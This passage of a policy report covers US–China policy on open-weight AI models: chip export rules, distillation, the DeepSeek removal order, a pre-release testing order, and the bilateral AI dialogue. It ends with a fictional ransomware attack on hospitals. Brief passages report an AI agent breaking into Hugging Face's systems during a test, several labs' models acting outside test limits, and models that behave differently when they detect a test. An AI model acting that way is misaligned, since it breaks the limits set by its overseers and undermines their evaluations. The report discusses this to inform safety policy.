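Whether the charge about chips holds depends on how Moonshot got access to them. On 31 May the Commerce Department had confirmed that its licence requirement covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026), so a Moonshot subsidiary that bought GB300 servers in Thailand without a licence would have broken the rules. But members of Congress had long complained that the rules did not cover renting time on someone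 else's servers, and the department wrote a new rule about this in November.

The distillation charge is plausible only for the last stage of K3's training. Fable was public for three days in June before the export order, and Anthropic restored it on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Moonshot therefore had at most about eighteen days of public access before it announced K3. It could have collected examples for post-training in that time, but it must have done most of the work on such a large model earlier. Moonshot may also have learned from older Claude models. In letters to lawmakers, Anthropic had already accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of this.

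Opponents of a ban responded quickly. On 22 July, 179 start-ups sent the administration a letter through the Little Tech Association, arguing that a ban would protect established companies and act as "a tax on intelligence". Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, wanted Washington to embrace Chinese AI. Sacks wrote that "The Kimi Panic needs to stop" and that the United States would keep winning if it avoided unnecessary rules.

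*Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026), a commentary, argues that an American ban on K3 would do little against hackers because everyone outside the United States could still download it. The commentary adds that defenders use Chinese models too. When an unreleased OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in 2026, Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as part of its response.

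These replies don't resolve the worry about dependence. A ban could reduce dependence fairly well because law-abiding companies would obey it, but it would fail against criminals, who would ignore it. In the public argument that July, hardly anyone on either side treated misuse by non-state actors as the main issue, although Bessent had given it in May as the reason for talking to Beijing.

Washington had imposed no general ban by mid-October, when Zhou reviewed its policy.

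### Testing before release

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that lets developers give the government early access to new models. He had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but put it off, reportedly after calls from Sacks and other industry leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

The order sets up classified tests run by the National Security Agency (NSA) (Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026). The law firm Pillsbury says the NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier plan had allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary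 Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*.

Those 30 days are especially valuable for an open-weight model, because the developer could still decide to keep the weights private after a serious finding. But the developer can also ignore the finding. Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* quotes a clause ruling out any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for publishing or releasing new models.

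In practice, a large American company may find it hard to refuse. Mondaq warns that staying out could bring national security scrutiny and damage a company's reputation. Lawfare calls the arrangement effectively a licensing system. Its two examples, both involving closed models, are the June export order against Anthropic and OpenAI's decision, at the government's request, to limit the first release of GPT-5.6.

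The order has little influence over a company in Beijing, which would be very unlikely to send unpublished weights to an American intelligence agency. The tests are also a poor basis for a shared standard because they are secret, so Chinese laboratories could not repeat them. CAISI publishes its methods and would be a better partner for developing a standard, though it cannot order a company in either country to withhold a model.

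### The missing rule on published weights

No American rule requires a licence to publish a model's weights. The Biden administration came closest in January 2025 with its "diffusion" framework, which controlled exports of advanced chips worldwide and of the weights of some closed models (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*). The control on weights exempted published ones and began at 10^26 training calculations, the same figure that appears in China's October draft. The Trump administration abandoned the framework on 13 May 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply (*BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*).

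Published weights escaped export controls because American export law generally does not cover published information. A law against publishing them would probably face a free-speech challenge, as export controls on encryption software did in the 1990s. It could also bind only developers within American jurisdiction. That is a good reason to include China in the discussion, but it also gives American developers a reason to resist any rule that China does not share.

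### Blacklists and purchasing bans

American suppliers need a licence, which is hard to get, to sell controlled goods to foreign organisations on the Commerce Department's Entity List. In 2025 an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the list. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that the administration had held off on adding them to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. DeepSeek was still off the list in mid-October, according to Zhou.

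Adding DeepSeek to the Entity List would limit what Americans can supply to it, such as chips. It would not stop Americans from downloading its models, though cautious lawyers might advise their clients against it. Listing could therefore slow the development of DeepSeek's next model, but the effect would take longer if the company could get its hardware elsewhere.

Purchasing bans restrict the user instead. A council created under a 2018 law reviews suppliers that might endanger government systems, and then the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the Pentagon or the director of national intelligence can exclude a supplier from the agencies each oversees (Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025)). DHS used this power against DeepSeek on 24 July, during the argument over K3, but did not publish the order until 20 October.

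Under the order, federal civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have, including other companies' products built with DeepSeek's models. Agencies can ask for exceptions if, for example, removal would disrupt critical work. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) lists the risks DHS cited. Most of them come from using DeepSeek's own website or app, which sends prompts and personal data to servers in China. An agency that ran downloaded weights on its own machines would avoid those risks. The only cited risk that clearly applies to the weights as well is that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities".

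The order does not apply to private companies or individuals (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that products built on DeepSeek's models are also hard to trace. The order names only DeepSeek and its affiliates, so an agency could replace a DeepSeek product with one built on Kimi or GLM.

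Two proposals in Congress would close that gap. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced in the House on 1 October, would bar the federal government from buying AI models made by "foreign entities of concern" or software that relies on those models. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to ban models associated with ten named Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu. The ban would also cover "derivative" models, which take a substantial part of their weights or training outputs from a banned model. Neither proposal was law when Zhou described them in October.

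The rule on derivatives could apply to American developers such as Thinking Machines, which used some text generated by Kimi K2.5 to train Inkling. If officials counted that text as a substantial part, the Pentagon could not use one of the few large open models that an American company has itself trained. If they read the rule narrowly, the Pentagon could use Inkling, but it would also be easier to disguise a Chinese model as an American one.

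### Distillation

To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions, records the answers and trains another model to imitate them. The answers are most useful when they include the stronger model's reasoning, because the other model then learns how to reach a result as well as the result itself. Developers throughout the industry distil models, often their own. American officials object to Chinese companies distilling American models on a large scale, in violation of the terms of service.

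On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued an advisory about it. Bot Mutiny quotes their finding that DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies had taken "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. Billions of tokens are a tiny amount compared with the trillions used to train a large model from scratch, but they can matter a great deal in post-training, where a small set of good worked examples can noticeably improve a model.

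Officials don't know how much distillation has contributed to China's progress. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters reported that one American official called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, protecting American models better would slow China's open models considerably.

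An advisory can warn companies but cannot stop the copying, though the companies can do more themselves. Zhou summarises several defences that Anthropic described in October. Anthropic stopped users from altering the record of a conversation in ways that expose the model's reasoning, and kept its older models from reading the reasoning of newer ones. It also built a detection system with a false-positive rate below 0.1 percent. If that rate applies to customers, the system could still wrongly flag up to 1,000 of every million honest customers.

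Anthropic reports that these defences cut the reasoning outsiders could extract by 90 to 99 percent. It also warns that distillers would move to less protected services, and asks other American companies to adopt similar measures. Sacks has suggested that such defences might make government action on open models less urgent.

### The November chip rule

On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from training models on American chips in third countries. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must now identify their end users. Data centres and chip exporters must also find out whether anyone in those countries indirectly owns or controls a customer. Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil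 need additional licences, because the department thinks chips sent there are more likely to end up elsewhere.

The rule took effect immediately, without the usual period for public comment, though companies with pending or continuing sales have 90 days to get the new licences. Its stated purpose, quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, is to prevent companies based in "countries of concern" from using American chips to train advanced models. The rule could make a successor to K3 slower or more expensive to train, particularly if Moonshot used Thai data centres as Kratsios alleged. It cannot affect chips already in China, and it gives Chinese developers another reason to buy from Huawei.

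The United States has both tightened and loosened its chip policy. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell China Nvidia's H200, an older and less powerful chip than the GB300. Officials now review these sales case by case instead of presuming they will refuse them.

### Which measures address misuse

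Most of these measures have little effect on a criminal who wants a Chinese open-weight model.

| Measure | Main purpose | Effect on that criminal |
|---|---|---|
| June testing order | finding cyber and other security risks before release | none, unless Chinese developers take part |
| CAISI's tests | assessing foreign models and their risks | none directly, but defenders get a warning |
| Entity List | denying technology to security risks and rivals | may delay stronger models |
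| DeepSeek removal order | protecting government data and systems | none |
| Distillation advisory | protecting American companies' models | may delay stronger models |
| November chip rule | keeping the lead in training | may delay stronger models |

Restrictions on chips and distillation could give defenders more time. Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous hacking skill in January and open models normally follow four months later. If the restrictions extend that delay to six months, hospitals and banks have until July instead of May to repair their systems. But the restrictions would delay useful skills just as much. They also apply only to Chinese developers, and no rule would prevent an American company from publishing an equally dangerous model in the meantime.

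The November rule might also make it riskier for a gang to run a model as large as K3 in a data centre, because the data centre has to identify its customers. The rule's drafters did not emphasise this benefit. However, the checks are mainly designed to find companies with ties to particular countries, so a gang that rents three servers through a front company in Spain would probably pass.

### Whether pressure helps or harms safety talks

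Opponents of a crackdown fear that banning Chinese models would undo "delicate and necessary progress" on AI safety with Beijing, according to the commentary on the K3 panic. The administration has sometimes acted as if it shared this concern. It left DeepSeek off the Entity List, and Trump suggested in November that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on a Singapore company to avoid a "blow up" in the relationship. The company was suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. When DHS published its order on DeepSeek, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security too far.

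McGuire argues for "maximum pressure" on the opposite assumption, that China will bargain seriously only when it is falling further behind. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reported in November that the chip rule and American companies' defences against distillation were both hurting Chinese developers.

Hurting Chinese developers gives Beijing a reason to bargain only if Washington is willing to ease the pressure in return. Washington did this in trade in November 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) paused a rule extending export restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, during a truce in which China suspended new controls on rare earths. Those controls gave Beijing leverage of its own. A similar deal on open weights would trade chips for limits on publishing, which MacCarthy and Schonander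 reject and which many in Congress would oppose.

So far the pressure has neither ended contact between the two governments nor produced visible concessions on open models. In September, after the sanctions threats of July, they agreed to set up a line of communication for serious AI incidents. Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi, on the day the November chip rule came out. When Americans raised distillation in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique, according to Reuters.

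Chip controls may also work against an agreement on open weights in particular. If Cheung and Wang are right that China supports openness largely because it is short of chips, a worse shortage would make open release more valuable to Chinese developers and limits on it harder to accept. Defences against distillation have less of this drawback. Anthropic can refuse a customer without Beijing's cooperation, and its refusal does not leave a Chinese company with fewer chips to serve its users.

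## How the government dialogue could handle open-weight models

The United States and China held their first official AI dialogue under Trump in New York on 20 September 2026. Days later they agreed to continue it and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They have not publicly put open-weight models on the agenda, or said who will staff the channel or what would trigger an alert. The easiest way to add open-weight models to the dialogue would be to agree on a shared set of tests, because both countries can already run tests on published models.

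### From Geneva to New York

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to start a government dialogue on AI, according to Fudan University. Its only round took place in Geneva in May 2024. A National Security Council official and the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology led the American delegation, and the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one. The dialogue lapsed when Donald Trump returned to office.

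Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the channel lapsed after the American staff changed because both governments had relied on generalists instead of the institutions that test models or have power over them. MacCarthy and Schonander remember the American delegation as more technical, but both accounts suggest that China sent nobody who could discuss testing in detail.

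After the May 2026 summit, the officials who ran the trade talks took over the dialogue. Quartz reported in July that Bessent would lead the American side, but that the participants and agenda were not yet settled. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that, days before the talks, he said the United States was open to discussing "shared risks". On 20 September, Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who leads China's trade negotiations with Washington. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in only one sentence, at the end. According to Lim and Kok, Bessent told reporters that Washington had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work.

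MOFCOM called the meeting the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This arrangement helps because the trade negotiators meet often and have access to both presidents, but a quarrel over tariffs or chips could stop the AI talks too. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington as threats to the wider détente.

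### Two versions of the September agreement

Xi and Trump met at the White House on 24 September. In Xinhua's account, Xi said the two countries could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. This is close to Bessent's concern in May about non-state actors, though Xi did not say whose misuse he meant. Xinhua reported that Trump also favoured continued dialogue, but that morning he had posted that he wanted to leave super intelligence, his new name for AI, "exactly where it is". *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) also quotes his line "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department.

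The two governments then published separate statements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes together. The American statement establishes a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a communication channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese statement calls these an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents", and puts the next exchange "in November 2026". The difference in names may be harmless, since the administration seems to use "super intelligence" for AI in general. But an American official who wanted a narrow channel could argue that a modified open-weight model in the hands of a gang is not a super intelligence, even though the Chinese wording clearly covers it.

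Neither statement defines an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements also don't specify who would staff the channel or what either government should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wants the two countries to name contact points, classify incidents and agree on emergency procedures, according to Lim and Kok. Naming contacts matters in a crisis. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US planes accidentally bombed China's embassy in Belgrade.

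The negotiators had in mind recent incidents that differed from criminal misuse. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) recounts that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Moonshot acted outside the limits of tests in the summer. The organisation running a test has records and can raise the alarm if a model escapes, but a developer has no such records when a criminal runs downloaded weights.

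### The round due in November

On 10 November Bessent said the coming Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue was partly meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". A week later the governments had not announced a separate date for the next round.

The presidents met on 19 November. According to Xinhua's readout, Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, and Trump named super intelligence, agriculture and energy as areas for cooperation. Four senior Chinese officials attended, including He Lifeng and Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff. The readout does not mention open-weight models or a session of the AI dialogue, but it says the two sides will draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, which could include a schedule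 for the dialogue.

Trump said afterwards that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that he and Xi had not defined "minimum", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he opposed global rules that could hold the technology back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

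Bessent gave his own account on 20 November. The main result on AI reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) is that humans should take part in any major military decision. Bessent also cited the use of "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks as a reason for American laboratories to stay ahead, but he did not say that he had raised these models with Beijing.

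It is therefore unclear whether a separate November round took place, who would have attended, or whether anyone discussed open models. On 24 November the Chinese business publication Caixin still described the next exchange as scheduled for that month. The two governments may have counted the Shenzhen meeting as the exchange they had promised. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

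### Who understands models and who can decide

Even if both presidents want results, the Asia Society expects another obstacle, which it calls the "expertise-authority gap". The people who know how to test models are usually not the ones with the authority to make decisions.

| Institution | What it could contribute | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | |
| Treasury | Bessent, who leads the talks and is close to Trump | a large staff and a traditional role in AI |
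| CAISI | model testing and close contact with American developers | power to regulate or block a release |
| National Security Agency | classified cyber tests and political weight | distance from espionage, which makes it awkward in early talks |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | defence of networks and infrastructure | a remit for wider model risks |
| Energy Department | classified nuclear-risk tests of Anthropic's models since 2024 | control over releases |
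| State Department | diplomacy and arms control | its own capacity to test models |
| **China** | | |
| MOFCOM | export controls and a role in the trade talks | freedom from stronger bodies, such as the state planning commission |
| Foreign Ministry | international negotiation | technical staff and the rank to direct other ministries |
| Cyberspace Administration | security assessments and registration of AI services | a specialised evaluator of frontier risks |
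| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | technical standards and industrial policy | authority over security agencies |
| Ministry of Public Security | policing of cybercrime | a remit for model risks beyond security |
| Shanghai AI Lab and similar institutes | model testing and foreign research contacts | authority to negotiate or regulate |

CAISI is the obvious American tester, but its position is weak. In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations while the government implemented the new executive order. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out in July, so the pause must have been short or partial. Still, a Chinese laboratory might reasonably doubt that CAISI could keep a promise to publish joint results.

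China has no equivalent agency. The nearest counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutes that does no testing itself, although several members do. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the US Entity List, which would make its participation awkward. The Asia Society hopes the dialogue will push Beijing to concentrate its testing in fewer, stronger institutions.

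The gap in authority over published weights is wider on the American side. No American agency has a licensing power like the one MOFCOM proposed in October, so Bessent could not promise that an American company would keep a dangerous model private.

Open weights remove one source of suspicion, because nobody has to ask for access to a model that is already on the internet. Chinese researchers have argued that a proper safety assessment requires access to the model, which officials in Washington can easily interpret as a demand for American technology.

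### Who would sit in a working group, and what it would do first

Loke and Casper don't say which institutions should join their proposed working group. Because of the gap the Asia Society describes, each delegation would need testers and at least one official who could take their findings to Bessent or He. CAISI could do most of the American testing, with help from the Energy Department on weapons risks and CISA on attacks against infrastructure. China could send the Shanghai AI Lab along with officials from MOFCOM and the Cyberspace Administration. The Asia Society suggests watching for Zeng Yi, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing, as a sign of how China will approach the talks.

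Lim and Kok point out that the incident proposal has no role for companies. A group on open weights could hardly work without them, since developers decide what to publish and hosting sites decide what to keep online. It should include companies that release weights, such as Moonshot and Nvidia, as well as Hugging Face and its Chinese equivalents. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly sell closed models, so if the group took advice only from them, they would help write the rules for cheaper competitors.

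The group would have plenty of published material to discuss at its first meeting. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, issued in September 2025, grades risks and covers cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. CAISI publishes its testing methods, and DeepSeek and Concordia AI have written specifically about open release. Experts could also discuss known incidents. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Chan recommended "selective sharing" at a Brookings event in October, which would begin with limited information, some of it already public. CrowdStrike's report on the four hacking groups would suit this approach because both governments could discuss it without revealing their own intelligence.

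A joint test of two old models, such as gpt-oss-120b and GLM-5.2, would be a sensible first project. CAISI and a Chinese laboratory would confirm that they had identical files, then run the same 50 hacking tasks before and after the same amount of fine-tuning. If one laboratory found that GLM-5.2 solved 20 tasks and the other found 21, both governments could use the result, but if they found 20 and 35, the testers would have to explain the difference before anyone based a rule on either number.

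Some experts at the Brookings event had similar ambitions. Matt Sheehan recommended technical exchanges on how to test models that behave differently when they detect a test, and on how to build sandboxes that can contain them. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a framework in favour of standards, principles and guidelines, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the necessary data. Joint tests would begin to produce some of that data.

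Biology might be an easier subject to discuss than hacking. The Asia Society notes that neither country wants weapons knowledge to spread to third parties, whereas Chinese operations against American infrastructure make cyber talks particularly sensitive. But biological test questions can reveal dangerous information, so hacking tasks based on old software flaws that have been fixed would be safer to exchange.

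The group would fail if nobody outside it saw its results, which is likely if Bessent's staff are too busy and the testers have nobody else to report to. It would also fail if either government publicised the other side's candid findings to discredit that side's models. Some American arguments for dialogue could add to fears of this. Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, said that talks help Washington see China's successes and failures and understand its vulnerabilities. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes her asking whether Americans want to be cut off from learning "how to exploit" them. This argument may persuade sceptics in Congress, but it also gives Chinese testers good reason to share less.

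### How much trust each arrangement needs

A shared list of tests needs the least trust, because each side can repeat the other's tests on published weights. The two sides mainly have to trust each other not to leak any private test questions they exchange.

Incident alerts need more trust, because the recipient often cannot check them. The receiving government has to believe that the alert is honest and not an attempt to find out how the recipient's defences work, and the sender has to believe that the recipient won't exploit the weakness described. But alerts are voluntary and can contain very little, so one government can start with a low-risk case and share more if the other responds well.

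Common release conditions need the most trust, because a developer has to meet them while the weights are still private. Suppose both countries agree that developers must fine-tune each strong model on hacking tasks before release and withhold the weights if it scores above a set threshold. An American official could test a Chinese model after its release, but could not stop a developer from releasing it on the basis of a false report.

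The legal scholar Gilad Abiri nevertheless argued in Caixin on 24 November that the dialogue should next cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Abiri welcomes the incident channel but notes that it is useful only after something has gone wrong. The argument is strongest for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the weights after an alert.

Abiri adds that an idea already adopted as American policy is an obstacle. The June executive order rules out mandatory licensing of releases, and Bessent has offered only an exchange of "best practices" for testing. MacCarthy and Schonander expect that Beijing would also resist if the discussion became a demand to restrict open source. The two governments could begin by asking their companies to publish test results before releasing the weights, while leaving the release decision to the developer. The tests would be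 run without external guardrails and after fine-tuning. American companies could do this voluntarily, and MOFCOM could require it of Chinese companies in return for a licence.

### An invented attack on American hospitals

The following case is fictional. In March 2027 a criminal gang encrypts the records of twelve American hospitals and demands a ransom. The gang has been using a Chinese open-weight model that was released six weeks earlier and that somebody has altered so it no longer refuses harmful requests. The model found a flaw in record-keeping software that about 1,000 hospitals use.

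The hospitals report the attack to the FBI and CISA, and CISA warns other hospitals. At first nobody knows that the gang used AI. On the fourth day, police seize a rented server that still contains the model's weights and logs, and CAISI matches the weights to the Chinese release. Without the server, investigators might never have identified the model, just as Bitdefender could not identify one after the attack on the British schools. In that case, Washington would have had no obvious reason to use an AI channel.

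**Deciding whether to send an alert.** Bessent has described the channel as a way for each government to report serious incidents involving its own models. In this case the American government knows about the incident, but the model is Chinese. The Chinese government could not have reported it, because neither it nor the developer could see what the gang was doing. The victim's government will often be the first to know when criminals use downloaded weights, so the rules should let either side report an incident involving any model. Public statements do not settle which government may report an incident or how serious it must be, so the two governments would also have to decide whether an attack on twelve hospitals qualifies.

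The statements don't name a sender or a recipient either. If Bessent's office contacts He Lifeng's, the message will reach China's leaders quickly, but neither office can analyse the model. CISA could instead contact CNCERT, China's national computer emergency team, which has the technical knowledge but cannot speak for the leadership. Using both routes at once would be best. Bessent would tell He Lifeng that the evidence points to criminals and that Washington is not accusing the Chinese state, while CISA sent the technical details. Bessent should send his message before the press reports that "Chinese AI" attacked American hospitals. If investigators suspected a group linked to the Chinese state, Washington would probably share much less.

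**What they can share.** CISA could send the name of the original model, the hash of the modified file, and the addresses of the gang's servers and the sites hosting the file. It could leave out patient data, the layout of hospital networks, the complete prompts and how police found the server. It should keep the software flaw secret until the manufacturer has a fix, since Chinese state hackers could use it too. In return, China's public security ministry could check whether any of the servers or suspects are in China. The developer could search its API records for similar requests and say whether its pre-release tests had revealed this ability. Neither would have to hand over customer records or unpublished weights.

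**What they can still do.** The gang already has the model, so the most urgent task is to repair the software. If 90 percent of the 1,000 hospitals install the fix within a week, 100 remain exposed, and CISA can contact them individually. The fix protects hospitals from anyone who tries to exploit the flaw, with or without AI. Hospitals may want an AI model to help search their networks, but a closed one might refuse. Roytburg reports that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told the UN Security Council that the company turned to a Chinese open model in the summer because safeguards on closed American ones had blocked its defence.

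Hugging Face can delete the modified model and closely related models, and Beijing can press Chinese sites to do the same, which Washington cannot do by itself. Deleting the model would hinder future gangs more than this one, but server companies can close this gang's accounts.

The two countries' laboratories could then repeat the attack in a sandbox to learn whether it depended on the model's skill or the gang's tools. If it depended on the model, they could add the task to the shared tests. The developer could run that test on its next model and give makers of hospital software early access to it before publishing the weights. MOFCOM could withhold the licence until the developer had done both, if the final export rules allowed it. If a gang had used Amazon's Ergo against hospitals in Shanghai, Beijing would expect the same of Washington, which could ask Amazon to delay its next model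 but has no clear power to order a delay.
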